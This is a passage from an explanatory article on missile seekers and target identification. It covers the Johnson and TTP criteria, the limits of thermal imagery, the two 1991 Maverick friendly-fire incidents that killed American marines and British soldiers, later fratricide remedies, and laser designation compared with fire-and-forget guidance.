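The next missile, the G model, is much further behind. It will have a new seeker, which the Army planned in 2017 to run without cooling gas. This should shorten the gunner's wait for a picture. A G-model missile failed in a flight test in fiscal year 2022, and the Army was still analysing the failure when DOT&E reported in March 2026. DOT&E expected development and testing to take another four years.

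Until then, soldiers will use the new sight with the existing missiles. They will be able to identify vehicles in more detail, even beyond the missile's 2,500-metre range. But before firing, they will still have to find the same vehicle in the older seeker's picture, and the two views will differ in detail more than before.

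## What a person can identify through seeker video

Engineers rate what people can make out through any camera by the same steps a Javelin gunner uses. Detection means seeing that something is there, recognition means seeing that it is, for example, a tank, and identification means seeing which kind of tank it is.

*The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), a report from the U.S. Army's night-vision laboratory, explains how testers score soldiers' answers. A soldier who mistakes a Soviet-designed T-72 tank for an American Sheridan has recognised it correctly, because both are tanks. Mistaking a Sheridan for a T-72 also counts as correct recognition, although that error could get an American crew killed. To identify the tank in these tests, the soldier must name the model but need not say whose it is, which the Army expects a Javelin gunner to find out.

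### Counting lines across the target

The best-known way of predicting what people can make out through a camera dates from 1958. John Johnson, who worked in the Army's night-vision branch, had observers look through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of parallel bars. He took the finest bars that the observers could tell apart and counted how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) would fit across the vehicle's smaller dimension, usually its height.

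For example, a vehicle 2.3 metres high, seen from 2,000 metres through a 64-pixel-wide seeker like the Javelin's, is about four pixels high, because each pixel covers about 55 centimetres at that distance. Each bar in a line pair needs at least one pixel, so four pixels can show at most two line pairs.

The table gives the number of line pairs that a group of observers needs for a 50 per cent chance of success, as reported in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015). The last column is the distance at which the vehicle in the example would have that many line pairs.

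| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 | 4,200 m |
| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 | 3,000 m |
| Recognition | Its class, such as tank or jeep | 4.0 | 1,050 m |
| Identification | Which member of the class it is | 6.4 | 660 m |

Two line pairs are therefore enough to detect the vehicle at 2,000 metres but too few to recognise it. A later formula gives the odds. If r is the number of line pairs available divided by the number in the table, the chance of success is

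P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

With two line pairs, the chance of detection is 94 per cent (r = 2), the chance of recognition is 11 per cent (r = 0.5) and the chance of identification is 3 per cent (r = 0.31).

The Javelin's original sight does about twice as well. It shows the vehicle in about eight rows, or four line pairs, enough for a 50 per cent chance of recognition. This fits the Army's 1988 requirement, which was only that a gunner could tell a tank from a truck through the sight. The gunner would have to be within about 1,240 metres, or half the missile's range, to have a 50 per cent chance of identifying the vehicle.

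These distances are rough. Johnson's figure for identification has a margin of 1.5 line pairs either way, and Sjaardema and colleagues write that Johnson knew the numbers would change with contrast and viewing angle. Later versions of the criteria use the square root of the target's visible area instead of its height, and require about three line pairs to tell tanks, trucks and personnel carriers apart. A seven-metre-long tank seen from the side has 3.7 line pairs at 2,000 metres, which meets that requirement.

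But part of that success is luck. Someone who guesses blindly among three classes gets a third of them right. If soldiers truly recognise a share p of the vehicles and guess the rest, their score is

p + (1 − p) ÷ 3,

so a score of 50 per cent means that they recognised only 25 per cent. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that recognising half without the lucky guesses takes about 5.4 line pairs, which the side-on tank does not have.

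### The metric that replaced Johnson's

Johnson's method rates a camera only by the finest bars that an observer can see through it. Two cameras can tie on that measure even if one of them shows larger, fainter features much more clearly, such as the edge of a turret against a hull. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call this a fundamental flaw and replace the single number with a sum over all levels of detail:

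TTP = ∫ √(C ÷ T(f)) df.

Here f is the fineness of the bars, C is the target's contrast, and T(f) is the lowest contrast an observer can see through the camera at that fineness. The sum covers every fineness at which C exceeds T(f).

Suppose two cameras have the same limit, but the target's contrast is typically nine times the threshold with one and four times with the other. The square roots are 3 and 2, so observers should be able to do the same task from 1.5 times as far away with the better camera. Johnson's method would predict the same distance for both. By 2011 the new metric was the Army's standard model, according to *TOD to TTP calibration* (2011).

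The old criteria tend to underestimate how much a viewer can make out with a camera that has a grid of detectors, and to overestimate it when the picture is noisy. The 11 per cent chance of recognition in the example may therefore be too low for a clean picture and too high for a grainy one.

The new model gives a difficulty score of 2 for detecting a vehicle in an uncluttered heat image, 14.5 for recognising it as a tank, truck or personnel carrier, and 23.3 for identifying it as one of twelve armoured vehicles. If contrast stays the same, the distance at which soldiers can do a task is inversely proportional to its score. Soldiers who could identify half of the vehicles at one kilometre could therefore recognise half at 1.6 kilometres and detect half at nearly 12. Haze would shorten the detection distance most, and even moderate clutter would cut it to about five kilometres.

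Crews can find and hit targets at distances where they cannot identify them. *Fratricide in Air-Land Operations*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Cruz, 1996), names this as a cause of fratricide.

The distance at which a person can identify a T-72 through a given camera depends on what else the vehicle could be. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of Egypt, an American ally in the 1991 war against Iraq, which owned both American M60 tanks and Soviet-designed T-62s. An Iraqi T-72 looks much more like a T-62 than an M60, so the difficulty of telling friend from foe depended partly on which tanks the Egyptians brought. When the laboratory removed three vehicles from its set of twelve, including two that resembled the T-72, the difficulty score for the other nine fell to 20.0. The same soldiers with the same camera could then have identified them about 17 per cent farther away.

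### What a narrow view leaves out

A seeker with a fixed number of pixels can show a vehicle in more detail only by showing less of what surrounds it. Halving the width and height of the view doubles the number of pixels across the vehicle, but the picture covers a quarter as much ground.

A closer view may make it easier to identify a vehicle's model, but it leaves out some of the surrounding ground. That ground may contain the best evidence of which side the vehicle belongs to, such as which bank of a river it is on.

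The operator can also lose track of where the camera is pointing. At three kilometres, the infrared Maverick's narrower view covers a patch of ground about 80 metres wide. A square of desert two kilometres on each side holds more than 600 such patches, and many look alike. A pilot who glances at the instruments may look back at the screen and see a similar vehicle in a different patch.

People search in a wide view and switch to a narrow one when something looks interesting. In search tests with many targets and a good camera, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that observers typically switched views three times before they found a target. They switched far more often if the camera was poorer or targets were scarce. Each switch gives the observer another chance to confuse objects. Clutter such as warm rocks can change the distance at which people find a target by a factor of four, which is a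 larger effect than almost any feature of the camera has.

### What a heat image does not show

In infrared pictures, the contrast between a target and its background changes with the time of day. Sand cools faster at night than many of the objects on it, so some targets in the 1991 war stood out best in the dark, according to GAO. But a vehicle that is cooler than the sand in the afternoon and warmer at midnight must be the same temperature as the sand at some point in between, which makes it harder to see then.

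Suppose the sand cools steadily from 45°C at 4 p.m. to 15°C at midnight, while a parked vehicle cools steadily from 40°C to 22°C. The vehicle starts 5 degrees colder than the sand and ends 7 degrees warmer, so they are the same temperature at about 7.20 p.m. The reverse can happen after sunrise, when the sand warms faster. Thick and thin parts of the vehicle also cool at different rates, so its outline may change shape as well as fade.

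Turning up the camera's gain can bring a faint vehicle back into view, but it also amplifies random noise from the detectors. The operator may then see a vehicle-sized patch with none of the detail needed to identify it.

A heat image also gives little indication of whether a vehicle can still fight. A vehicle that has just burnt may be hotter than one with its engine running. Days later, its hull may still warm up in the sun much as an intact one does. An anti-tank weapon may leave a hole only a few centimetres wide, while each pixel in the example covers 55 centimetres.

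Heat images are also unfamiliar, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that untrained people find them very difficult to interpret. Dyer and O'Kane write in *CVIPLUS* that when the Army issued the first thermal sights for its TOW and Dragon anti-tank missiles in the 1970s, it had no materials for teaching soldiers to find and identify targets with them.

In 2000, soldiers using infrared sensors still could not easily tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, according to Stacie Taylor, a scientist at an Army intelligence centre. Nextgov's *Site trains soldiers on battlefield IDs* (2000) reports that she built a website of thermal images after gunnery and aviation schools kept asking for them.

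### What pilots reported from 1991

GAO interviewed more than 100 pilots and planners for its evaluation of the 1991 air campaign. Pilots praised the infrared sensors for letting them fight at night. But they said that from high altitude, and even from lower altitude in humid air, they could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether an earlier attack had already hit it.

Part of the reason was distance. After early losses to ground fire, a general ordered pilots to stay high, and they released most of their bombs from above 12,000 to 15,000 feet (about 3,700 to 4,600 metres). Some F/A-18 pilots said they were sometimes seven miles from a target, where even aircraft hangars, which are many times the size of a tank, looked "tiny" and were hard to recognise. The weather was also the worst in the region for 14 years, with cloud over at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the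 war's 43 days.

This testimony covers several kinds of sensor, many of which were not part of a missile. But for the A-10, which fired most of the Mavericks, the only sensor GAO lists for finding targets is the Maverick itself. A-10 pilots searched for targets through the camera in the missile's nose.

Commanders had told some pilots to save Mavericks and laser-guided bombs for valuable targets such as tanks, personnel carriers and artillery, and not to use them on trucks. To follow that order reliably, a pilot had to tell trucks from those targets, which pilots said they often could not do.

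The interviews do not show how often pilots chose wrongly, and the published evaluation omits some classified passages on infrared sensors. GAO says the choice was easier because the desert was flat and open and Iraqi units set out their tanks in predictable patterns. Many of those at the front stayed in the same place for nearly six weeks, so pilots had little trouble distinguishing them from friendly forces. A pilot could be fairly sure from a vehicle's location that it was Iraqi, even if he could not tell from the picture what it was or whether it still worked.

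### How often trained soldiers are wrong

The tests behind the Army's new metric used infrared and daylight pictures of twelve armoured vehicles, including the American M1 and M60 tanks and the Soviet-designed T-55, T-62 and T-72. The pictures showed each vehicle from twelve angles at a distance of 125 metres. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs blurred the pictures, added noise or reduced the contrast, then asked soldiers to name the vehicle.

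Each test used between 9 and 23 soldiers experienced with thermal cameras. Before starting, each soldier had to identify at least 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly in a preliminary test, and most identified all of them.

Even with the clearest pictures, the groups identified only about 90 per cent of vehicles correctly on average. Some soldiers made no mistakes, but every group of about 20 made some. The researchers could not link these errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and they did not know whether soldiers would make mistakes at the same rate in the field. With poorer pictures, scores fell further, towards the 8 per cent expected from guessing among twelve vehicles.

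The 10 per cent error rate includes calling a T-62 a T-72, even if both are hostile, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers mistook friends for enemies. The tests were easier than combat in some ways, because the soldiers were not under fire and knew that every picture showed one of twelve vehicles they had studied.

Johnson's original work used a limited number of objects. In *Human recognition of infrared images II*, Sanders and Currin (1991) used many more vehicles and tested the choice between friend and foe separately from identification. The friend-or-foe test is closer to the decision a gunner faces because it does not count harmless confusion between two enemy models as an error.

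Training helps people recognize vehicles in thermal images. *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training* (O'Kane and O'Connor, 1998) describes how 109 soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas tried software that taught them the shapes and positions of a vehicle's heat sources, mainly the engine. The researchers judged the software effective.

People also differ in how well they identify vehicles. *Target Identification Predictor Study* compared this ability in 208 junior soldiers with their scores in classroom vehicle training and in a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complicated drawings. Together the scores explained 33 per cent of the variation in how well the soldiers identified vehicles. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that models of target detection usually leave out such differences. A model that correctly predicts a group's average may still be badly wrong about an individual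 operator.

### Radio, maps and better sights

Besides the seeker's picture, soldiers and pilots have maps, briefings, radios and often a better camera. Laboratory tests deliberately remove this help. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs recommend keeping observers away from the test site so that the image is their only clue. The tests therefore measure what the picture contributes, and crews may do much better with the other help they have.

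The chance that a vehicle the crew calls hostile is actually friendly depends on how many friendly vehicles are in the area. Suppose a crew can tell friend from foe in the picture nine times out of ten. If 95 of the 100 vehicles in an area are hostile, the crew will call about 86 hostile, and on average half a vehicle among them will be friendly, or about one in 170. If half of the vehicles are friendly, a crew with the same skill will call 50 hostile, and five of those will be friendly, or one in ten.

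The reply is therefore strong for most of the 1991 air campaign, when Iraqi units sat in known positions away from coalition troops. It is weaker once the two sides are moving among each other, which is when crews most need the picture to correct a wrong map or message. Mavericks hit friendly vehicles in two incidents in 1991. Cruz blames most fratricide between aircraft and ground forces on crews losing track of who is where and being unable to positively identify the target. A picture with enough detail can catch a mistake of location, but not if friend and foe are both warm patches four pixels high.

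A radio description of a target helps only if the crew matches it to the right object. A controller may describe an enemy tank beside a road, and the pilot may find a truck beside a different road. If the pilot can't tell a tank from a truck on the screen, the truck will seem to fit the description.

Cruz lists several aids that do not require a soldier to recognise a vehicle's shape, including satellite-navigation receivers, lights, beacons that reply to a signal, and cloth panels that show up in thermal sights. These could make a friendly vehicle much easier to identify, but a missing panel does not prove that a vehicle is hostile. A panel also has to be large enough to see. In the example, a panel one metre wide would cover only about two pixels at 2,000 metres.

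A separate, better sight like the Javelin's shows the gunner more detail, but the gunner still has to find the same vehicle in the seeker's coarser picture. In 1991, the A-10 had no better camera than the seeker. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon fitted its most advanced targeting sensors to many more aircraft. GAO wrote in 1997 that these sensors still had narrow fields of view and, at medium altitude, too little resolution to tell targets apart.

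Even a perfectly sharp picture would not be enough to tell whose vehicle it is if both sides use the same model. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin warns that many NATO and partner countries still operate Soviet-era vehicles. It says units should receive updated profiles of the enemy vehicles in their area before each mission, because general familiarity with vehicle types is no longer enough.

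## Maverick missiles that hit friendly vehicles in 1991

Mavericks hit friendly vehicles in two incidents in 1991, killing seven American marines and nine British soldiers. All three missiles came from A-10s, whose pilots were supposed to lock each one on a target before firing. Investigators thought the missile in the first incident had probably malfunctioned. In the second, two missiles hit vehicles that the pilots had mistaken for Iraqi tanks.

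### Friendly fire in the war as a whole

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress, attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the war, or 24 per cent, to friendly fire. That seemed extraordinary because military writers had usually put the share at about 2 per cent. The Office thought their figure was far too low and that 15 to 20 per cent might be normal. The share in 1991 was also higher because the enemy killed few Americans.

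Ground units caused most of the American friendly-fire deaths. According to Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*, the Pentagon counted 16 incidents between ground units, with 24 killed and 57 wounded, and nine attacks from the air, with 11 killed and 15 wounded. Three other incidents hurt nobody. A single Maverick therefore caused seven of the 11 American deaths from air attacks. These totals exclude the British dead.

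Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) gives a much higher figure, 81 Americans killed by their own ground units. This can't be right, since it is more than twice the total killed by friendly fire of every kind. The Pentagon's 24 killed and 57 wounded add up to 81, so the magazine probably counted the wounded as dead.

### The strike at Observation Post 4

On the evening of 29 January, Iraqi tanks attacked a Marine outpost on the border between Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Battle Al Khafji* describes how a company of light armoured vehicles went forward to cover the outpost's withdrawal. The company had 19 LAV-25s, which are wheeled vehicles with a cannon, and seven similar vehicles with anti-tank missiles and thermal sights. One missile crew asked permission to fire at what it believed was an Iraqi tank. Its missile hit another of the company's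 vehicles a few hundred yards ahead and killed four marines.

The company then called in aircraft and marked the Iraqi tanks by firing at them, so that pilots could follow the glowing tracer rounds. This had worked with earlier aircraft, but the pilots of the last two A-10s had trouble seeing anything on the ground. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, the marines marked a T-55 tank twice, and both times the lead pilot failed to find it. The pilot then dropped a flare so that the ground controller could give the tank's direction and distance from it.

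The flare landed a few metres behind a Marine LAV-25. The controller, Corporal Russell Zawalick, was directing aircraft with live weapons for the first time, while an officer guided him. He told the A-10 that the flare marked a friendly position and gave directions from there to the enemy. According to the division's history, the tank was 1,000 metres north-east of the flare. A rifleman jumped out of the LAV-25 to bury the flare, but the second A-10 fired a Maverick that hit the vehicle and killed seven marines.

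The commander of a neighbouring company saw one aircraft drop the flare and the other fire, so there is little doubt where the missile came from. Some accounts, including the Marine Corps history *Liberating Kuwait*, place the strike in the early hours of 30 January. But according to the division's history, the company had already pulled back and handed over the outpost by 11.51 p.m. on the 29th.

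### What went wrong with the January missile

At first, officials doubted that an American missile had killed any of the marines. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted one as saying, "We believe it didn't happen." On 3 February the Defense Department accepted that an American aircraft had hit the vehicle. According to a chronology on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's website on the war, the department said that day that the pilot had misidentified the vehicle in very close combat, with similar Iraqi vehicles nearby. The same announcement wrongly attributed the other four deaths to Iraqi fire, so it is not a very reliable source.

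By August the official explanation had changed. The Pentagon's list of incidents, printed in Stars and Stripes (1991), gives the cause as a missile that "malfunctioned in flight". The Marine Corps' battle history reports that the investigation by the marines' headquarters in the Gulf also found that a malfunction was the most likely cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the missile had apparently lost its lock on an Iraqi target. A faulty seeker could cause that, so this account is compatible with a malfunction. Time instead reported that the hot exhaust of the Marine vehicle, which stood between the aircraft and an Iraqi tank, had diverted the missile.

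The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* reports that investigators found the vehicle was about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target. Zawalick, however, had described a tank only 1,000 metres from the vehicle. If both figures are right, the pilot was aiming at something at least 5,000 metres from that tank.

The distance between the Marine vehicle and the intended target matters because a seeker can be diverted only by something in its view. The infrared Maverick's wider field of view is three degrees. If the aircraft was 500 metres above the ground, with the vehicle three kilometres ahead and the target directly beyond it, a gap of 1,000 metres would put the two 2.3 degrees apart, so both could appear in the picture. A gap of 6,000 metres would put them 6.3 degrees apart. The exhaust explanation therefore fits the smaller distance much better, unless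 the aircraft was flying very low. The Marine Corps' accounts of the strike do not mention exhaust.

A complete loss of guidance is also a poor explanation for the hit. The company had about 25 vehicles left, each covering roughly 16 square metres, or 400 square metres in all. A missile landing at random within a square kilometre would hit one of them about once in 2,500 times. More likely, the seeker was tracking the vehicle, or the flare burning beside it, when the missile arrived.

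The missile could have locked on to the friendly vehicle before launch. Colonel Thomas Lyon, an A-10 pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that searching at night with the Maverick's display was like "looking through a soda straw". A pilot who was struggling to see the ground and knew that the flare was a reference point could easily have mistaken the warm vehicle next to it for the target. The pilot may also have fired without a good lock, as happened in about 6 per cent of the launches filmed by one A-10 squadron.

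However, the investigators had evidence that the public has never seen. Their reasons might have become public when families of the dead sued Hughes Aircraft, the missile's maker, over an alleged manufacturing defect. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, Judge Letts (1993) noted that the government held and had examined a part recovered from the missile. But the government claimed state secrecy over the missile's capabilities, A-10 tactics and the rules for opening fire, and Letts dismissed the case. He wrote that the families had no evidence against the manufacturer and that Hughes might have blamed pilot error or a design fault, but no court tested any of these explanations.

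Another possible cause emerged in 1994, when Lucas Aul, a maker of electronics for missile launchers, pleaded guilty to falsifying test results. In the Los Angeles Times' *Marine Widow's Retreat to Disillusionment* (1994), a company spokeswoman said its unit was not on the aircraft in question, and a Marine spokesman said people might never know exactly what had happened.

The official findings describe a malfunction, possibly a lost lock, as only the most likely cause. The published facts fit a mistaken lock at least as well, and the exhaust explanation has the least evidence. If the missile malfunctioned, the pilot may have chosen the right target and the missile hit the marines anyway, whereas a mistaken lock would mean that the pilot chose their vehicle by mistake. Zawalick knew that the vehicle was friendly, but he could not see the seeker's picture, and nobody could call the missile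 back.

### The attack on the Warriors

Archie Hamilton, Britain's armed forces minister, gave the fullest public account of the February attack on 24 July 1991, when he summarised the findings of a British board of inquiry for Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

At about 3 p.m. on 26 February, a company of the Royal Regiment of Fusiliers was reorganising under a clear sky in flat desert in southern Iraq. Its roughly 37 vehicles included Warriors, which are tracked troop carriers. Engineers were about to blow up captured Iraqi guns, so the commander ordered everyone back into their vehicles to move away. As one platoon obeyed, a Warrior exploded. A second Warrior drove in front of it to help, and exploded just after its crew began to move the casualties. Soldiers saw A-10s in the area but at first suspected mines.

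Two earlier flights of American aircraft had attacked Iraqi armour at a map position the British had given as PT6857. The air liaison officer at the British division's headquarters intended the two A-10s to attack the same target. He said he gave them this grid reference, but the pilots said they never received one. They looked instead for a place that matched a description from the pilot of a departing F-16.

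Near the place they had picked out, the pilots saw what they took for about 50 Iraqi T-54 or T-55 tanks and support vehicles heading north. The lead pilot made two passes, at 15,000 and 8,000 feet (about 4,600 and 2,400 metres), and saw no friendly markings through binoculars. Each aircraft then fired one infrared Maverick from about 9,000 feet (2,700 metres), and each missile destroyed a vehicle. Only the lead aircraft made these passes, so the second pilot may have relied on the leader's identification.

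The pilots also had reason to think that no allies were nearby, because they had been told that there were no friendly forces within ten kilometres of the target. The vehicles were closer than that to the spot the pilots had identified as the target, but the assurance was reliable only if they had identified the right spot.

The two map positions show how far off that was. When the liaison officer asked where the attack had taken place, the lead pilot gave PT 418518. In this system the first half of the number gives the distance east and the second half the distance north. PT6857 is the square whose corner lies 68 kilometres east and 57 north within the map zone, so its middle is at 68.5 and 57.5. PT 418518 is a smaller square with its middle at 41.85 and 51.85. The distance between them is

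√((68.5 − 41.85)² + (57.5 − 51.85)²) ≈ 27 kilometres.

British planners had kept more than 15 kilometres between any air target and their own troops, as the procedures allowed, and the board judged that this should have been enough. But the pilots were wrong about the target's position by 27 kilometres, so the buffer around it did not protect the company.

The pilots' report of 50 vehicles reached the liaison officer after the missiles had hit. He then realized the mistake, because the report was so unlike earlier descriptions of the target. He would probably have stopped the attack if the pilots had told him the number of vehicles or their position before firing.

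### What the inquiries left open

The board blamed neither the Fusiliers nor the liaison officer, and did not establish whether the American pilots were at fault. Several factual disagreements remain:

| Question | British evidence | Pilots' account | What the board found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pilots get a grid reference? | The liaison officer said he passed it | They never received it | A conflict of evidence |
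| What were the vehicles doing? | The platoon had been parked for about 15 minutes and was starting to leave | About 50 vehicles were heading north | No explanation for the difference |
| Could the pilots see the markings? | The vehicles carried them, though hatches or equipment may have hidden some panels | They saw none | No finding |
| Why did the pilots see tanks? | Another flight identified the vehicle types from 14,000 feet (4,300 metres) | They were sure the vehicles were hostile | Could not establish why |

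The other flight was a reconnaissance mission that the liaison officer sent to check. Its crew saw the Warriors' fluorescent panels from 6,000 feet (1,800 metres), which was lower than either of the A-10's passes. A panel seen from 8,000 feet takes up only 56 per cent as much of the view as it does from 6,000 feet. The A-10 pilots so have some excuse for missing the panels, but less for mistaking the vehicles, since they had flown well below 14,000 feet. The comparison with the reconnaissance crew is not quite fair, because that crew may have known that they were looking for British vehicles. The British commander of the operation also pointed out that light, weather and angle of view can critically affect what a pilot makes out.

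Nor is the seeker's picture likely to have corrected the mistake, because the panels' colour would not appear in infrared.

John Hughes, a member of Parliament for Coventry, raised further doubts in a debate that December, also in Hansard (1991). He cited soldiers who said the A-10s had flown as low as 150 feet (46 metres), where the markings would have been hard to miss. He also cited a press report that either the liaison officer had not used a secret code word for verifying messages, or the pilots had not known it. He asked why pilots who believed they had found 50 tanks fired only two missiles. One dead soldier's father thought the pilots had recognised their mistake. They may have, but they then reported attacking Iraqi vehicles and gave the position that exposed the error.

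On 18 May 1992, a coroner's jury in Oxford judged the pilots more harshly than the board had, finding that they had killed the nine soldiers unlawfully. Time reports that the jury faulted them for not verifying map coordinates before firing. According to a member of Parliament in Hansard (1992), the coroner had told the jury to return this verdict only if it thought the pilots reckless, not merely careless. The United States had sent the pilots' sworn statements, so the jury could read their account but not question it. No trial followed, because English courts could not try foreigners for manslaughter committed abroad.

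The jury's criticism applies whether or not the liaison officer passed the grid reference to the pilots. By their own account, the pilots attacked without one. If the officer did pass it, the pilots never confirmed it, and nobody insisted that they should. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots believed they were in the right place, while the forces on the ground believed the pilots knew where they were.

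Because a person had to lock each missile, the lead pilot had a chance to refuse to fire. He looked twice, but mainly for signs that the vehicles were friendly, and when he found none, he continued to believe they were hostile. The missiles then tracked the vehicles accurately, so a better tracker would not have saved anyone.

### Remedies for location and identification

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, fratricide usually results from a chain of mistakes, any of which someone could have corrected. Its chapter on prevention, *Avoiding Fratricide*, cites a computer simulation in which friendly-fire losses disappeared if forces either knew exactly where everyone was or could identify every target perfectly. Either ability would have saved the Fusiliers. An Army study of 58 earlier incidents, from the Second World War to Vietnam, attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination and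 26 per cent to misidentified targets.

The Marines began tightening coordination before their vehicle was hit at the outpost. After A-10s strafed marines on 23 January, Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, their commander in the Gulf, moved a control line five kilometres north. Aircraft attacking south of it had to work with a Marine controller. The A-10s on 29 January were already working with one, so this rule alone could not have prevented the strike. The Marines then put one of their own qualified controllers aboard each airborne command aircraft, with authority over strikes in four areas including southern Kuwait. Boomer also ordered an investigation into how to prevent such deaths, and the Marines carried out its recommendations before the ground invasion.

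Coalition vehicles carried fluorescent panels and a painted inverted V. In Hansard's *Gulf Conflict*, Hamilton explained that no secure and effective electronic identification system for ground forces existed at the time. The V, like the panels, could be missed at long range. On 27 February, British tank crews using thermal sights fired on two British Spartan vehicles that were too far away to see with the naked eye, and the crews could not make out the V.

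After the war, the British board recommended that controllers always include a grid reference, or latitude and longitude, in a pilot's instructions, and that the pilot always acknowledge it. This directly addressed the February failure and required almost no extra effort. The board also called for a study of recognition systems that would work from the air. Work on both was still under way in May 1992.

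The American measures included training as well as equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Takes Aim at ‘Friendly Fire’ Losses* reports that the U.S. Army set aside $20 million and added simulated friendly vehicles to exercises so crews could practise holding their fire. The U.S. Air Force planned equipment to let ground controllers send a target's details directly to the aircraft as data. The Army also began work on a device that would send a vehicle a coded radio signal that a friendly vehicle would answer automatically.

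Twelve years later, as another war with Iraq approached, some of this was in use. Stars and Stripes reports that satellite positioning was becoming standard in American Army vehicles, and some crews could see one another's positions on a shared display. The Army was producing 61-by-76-centimetre panels that changed how a vehicle looked through a thermal sight. NATO had agreed a standard for electronic identification, but its members did not plan to demonstrate the systems until later in 2003. Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Larpent, who had commanded the Fusiliers' battalion in 1991, said he had heard talk but seen no solution.

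In March 2003, American pilots attacked a British convoy near Basra and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, they had seen the orange panels on the British vehicles but took them for Iraqi missile launchers. An American inquiry cleared the pilots, but a British military board found that they had broken procedure by opening fire without asking ground controllers for clearance.

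## Laser designation compared with fire-and-forget lock-on

Nobody could stop or redirect the Mavericks that hit American and British vehicles in 1991 once they had been launched. A laser-guided missile gives people another chance to prevent such a mistake, because someone has to keep a laser on the target while the missile flies and can move the beam or switch it off. Britain later added laser guidance to a fire-and-forget missile called Brimstone, partly to keep a person involved until impact. But the usefulness of this extra chance depends on how much the person with the laser knows about the target, and the time left to act decreases as the missile flies.

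### How a missile follows a laser spot

In semi-active laser guidance, an operator points a laser, called a designator, at the target, and the missile homes on the reflection. The designator emits pulses of invisible near-infrared light. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999) explains that the designator and seeker share a pulse code, so the seeker responds only to the right laser.

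The laser seeker stores only the beam's code, with no picture of the target. This is even less than a contrast tracker stores, which is the target's size and brightness pattern. If the operator moves the beam from a tank to a haystack, the missile turns towards the haystack.

Hellfire, the best-known weapon of this kind, is no longer used only against tanks. Air Combat Command's *AGM-114* (2022) also lists boats, buildings and people as targets. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft carry the Maverick E, which uses the same kind of guidance.

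Laser light can reflect from objects other than the one in the operator's cross hairs. At a distance of four kilometres, a beam that spreads by one thousandth of a radian makes a spot four metres wide. The front of a tank is about 3.5 metres wide and 2.4 metres high, so part of the spot lands on whatever is behind it. Dirty olive-drab metal reflects 2 to 30 per cent of the light, while brick reflects 55 to 90 per cent. If 60 per cent of the beam falls on a tank that reflects 10 per cent, and the rest falls on a brick wall that reflects 70 per cent, the tank sends back 6 per cent of the light and the wall 28 per cent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a seeker always locks on to the strongest return in its view, which here would be the wall.

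### One tank, attacked both ways

A missile that averages 250 metres a second takes 16 seconds to reach a tank four kilometres from the helicopter that fired it.

If the crew uses the helicopter's own laser, it has to keep the tank in sight for much or all of the missile's flight. With an image lock, the crew could take cover as soon as the missile left, but the helicopter must first come into view because the seeker has to lock onto the tank before launch. A Hellfire crew can stay out of view if a soldier closer to the tank aims the laser, because the seeker can find the laser spot in flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "fire and forget", which is true only for the helicopter crew. The soldier must stay where the tank is visible, and an enemy with laser detectors may notice the beam.

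The difference grows with the number of targets. In the manual's example, guiding four Hellfires one at a time takes 80 seconds of laser time. If the crew launches them in quick succession, the operator can move the spot from one target to the next and finish in 32 seconds at best. Several operators can mark different targets at once, each using a different code, but this takes more coordination. A crew with four image-locked missiles has to find and lock onto each tank separately, but all four missiles can then fly at once without anybody guiding them.

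Smoke and cloud interfere with both methods. The laser reaches only slightly farther than a person can see, and smoke can reflect enough of the beam that the seeker homes on it instead of the target. Dust from the first missile may also hide the next target from the operator. An infrared seeker may see through some of this, but if a thick cloud covers the tank in mid-flight, the operator cannot help its tracker. A laser operator can notice the problem and perhaps have somebody with a clearer view designate the target. Low cloud matters less to a Hellfire that locks on after launch, since it can detect the laser spot once it has a clear view.

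If the tank drives off at 36 kilometres an hour, it covers 160 metres during the flight. An image tracker follows it automatically, while a laser operator has to keep the beam on it by hand or with a tracking sight, and any wobble moves the laser spot more at longer range. The operator does better than the image tracker if the tank disappears behind a barn for a few seconds. The manual allows the operator to mark a nearby point until the tank reappears. The classical trackers described earlier might stay on the barn, because they cannot infer that the tank is behind it.

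### Moving the spot or switching it off

Suppose a bus drives up to the tank six seconds before impact, when the missile is still 1,500 metres away. The operator has to shift the missile's line of flight by about 1.9 degrees to make it land 50 metres to one side. Two seconds before impact, when the missile is 500 metres away, moving the impact point the same distance requires a change of about 5.7 degrees. The operator also needs time to notice the bus and decide what to do, and needs a harmless place to put the laser spot.

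The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow an operator to move the laser spot to a nearby target, but only slowly and without interrupting the beam. They warn that even this may make the attack fail. Failure may be acceptable if the aim is to avoid hitting a bus, but the missile will still land somewhere.

Only the laser-guided Maverick comes close to letting its operator cancel an attack by switching off the laser. If it loses the spot, it flies up and over the target, and its warhead does not explode. A Paveway III laser-guided bomb flies on level past the target if it detects no laser light. But the manual warns that cutting the beam does not generally make friendly troops safe, because an unguided weapon continues roughly in the direction of its release. Troops between the release point and the target could then be in more danger than before.

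### Brimstone: from radar to laser

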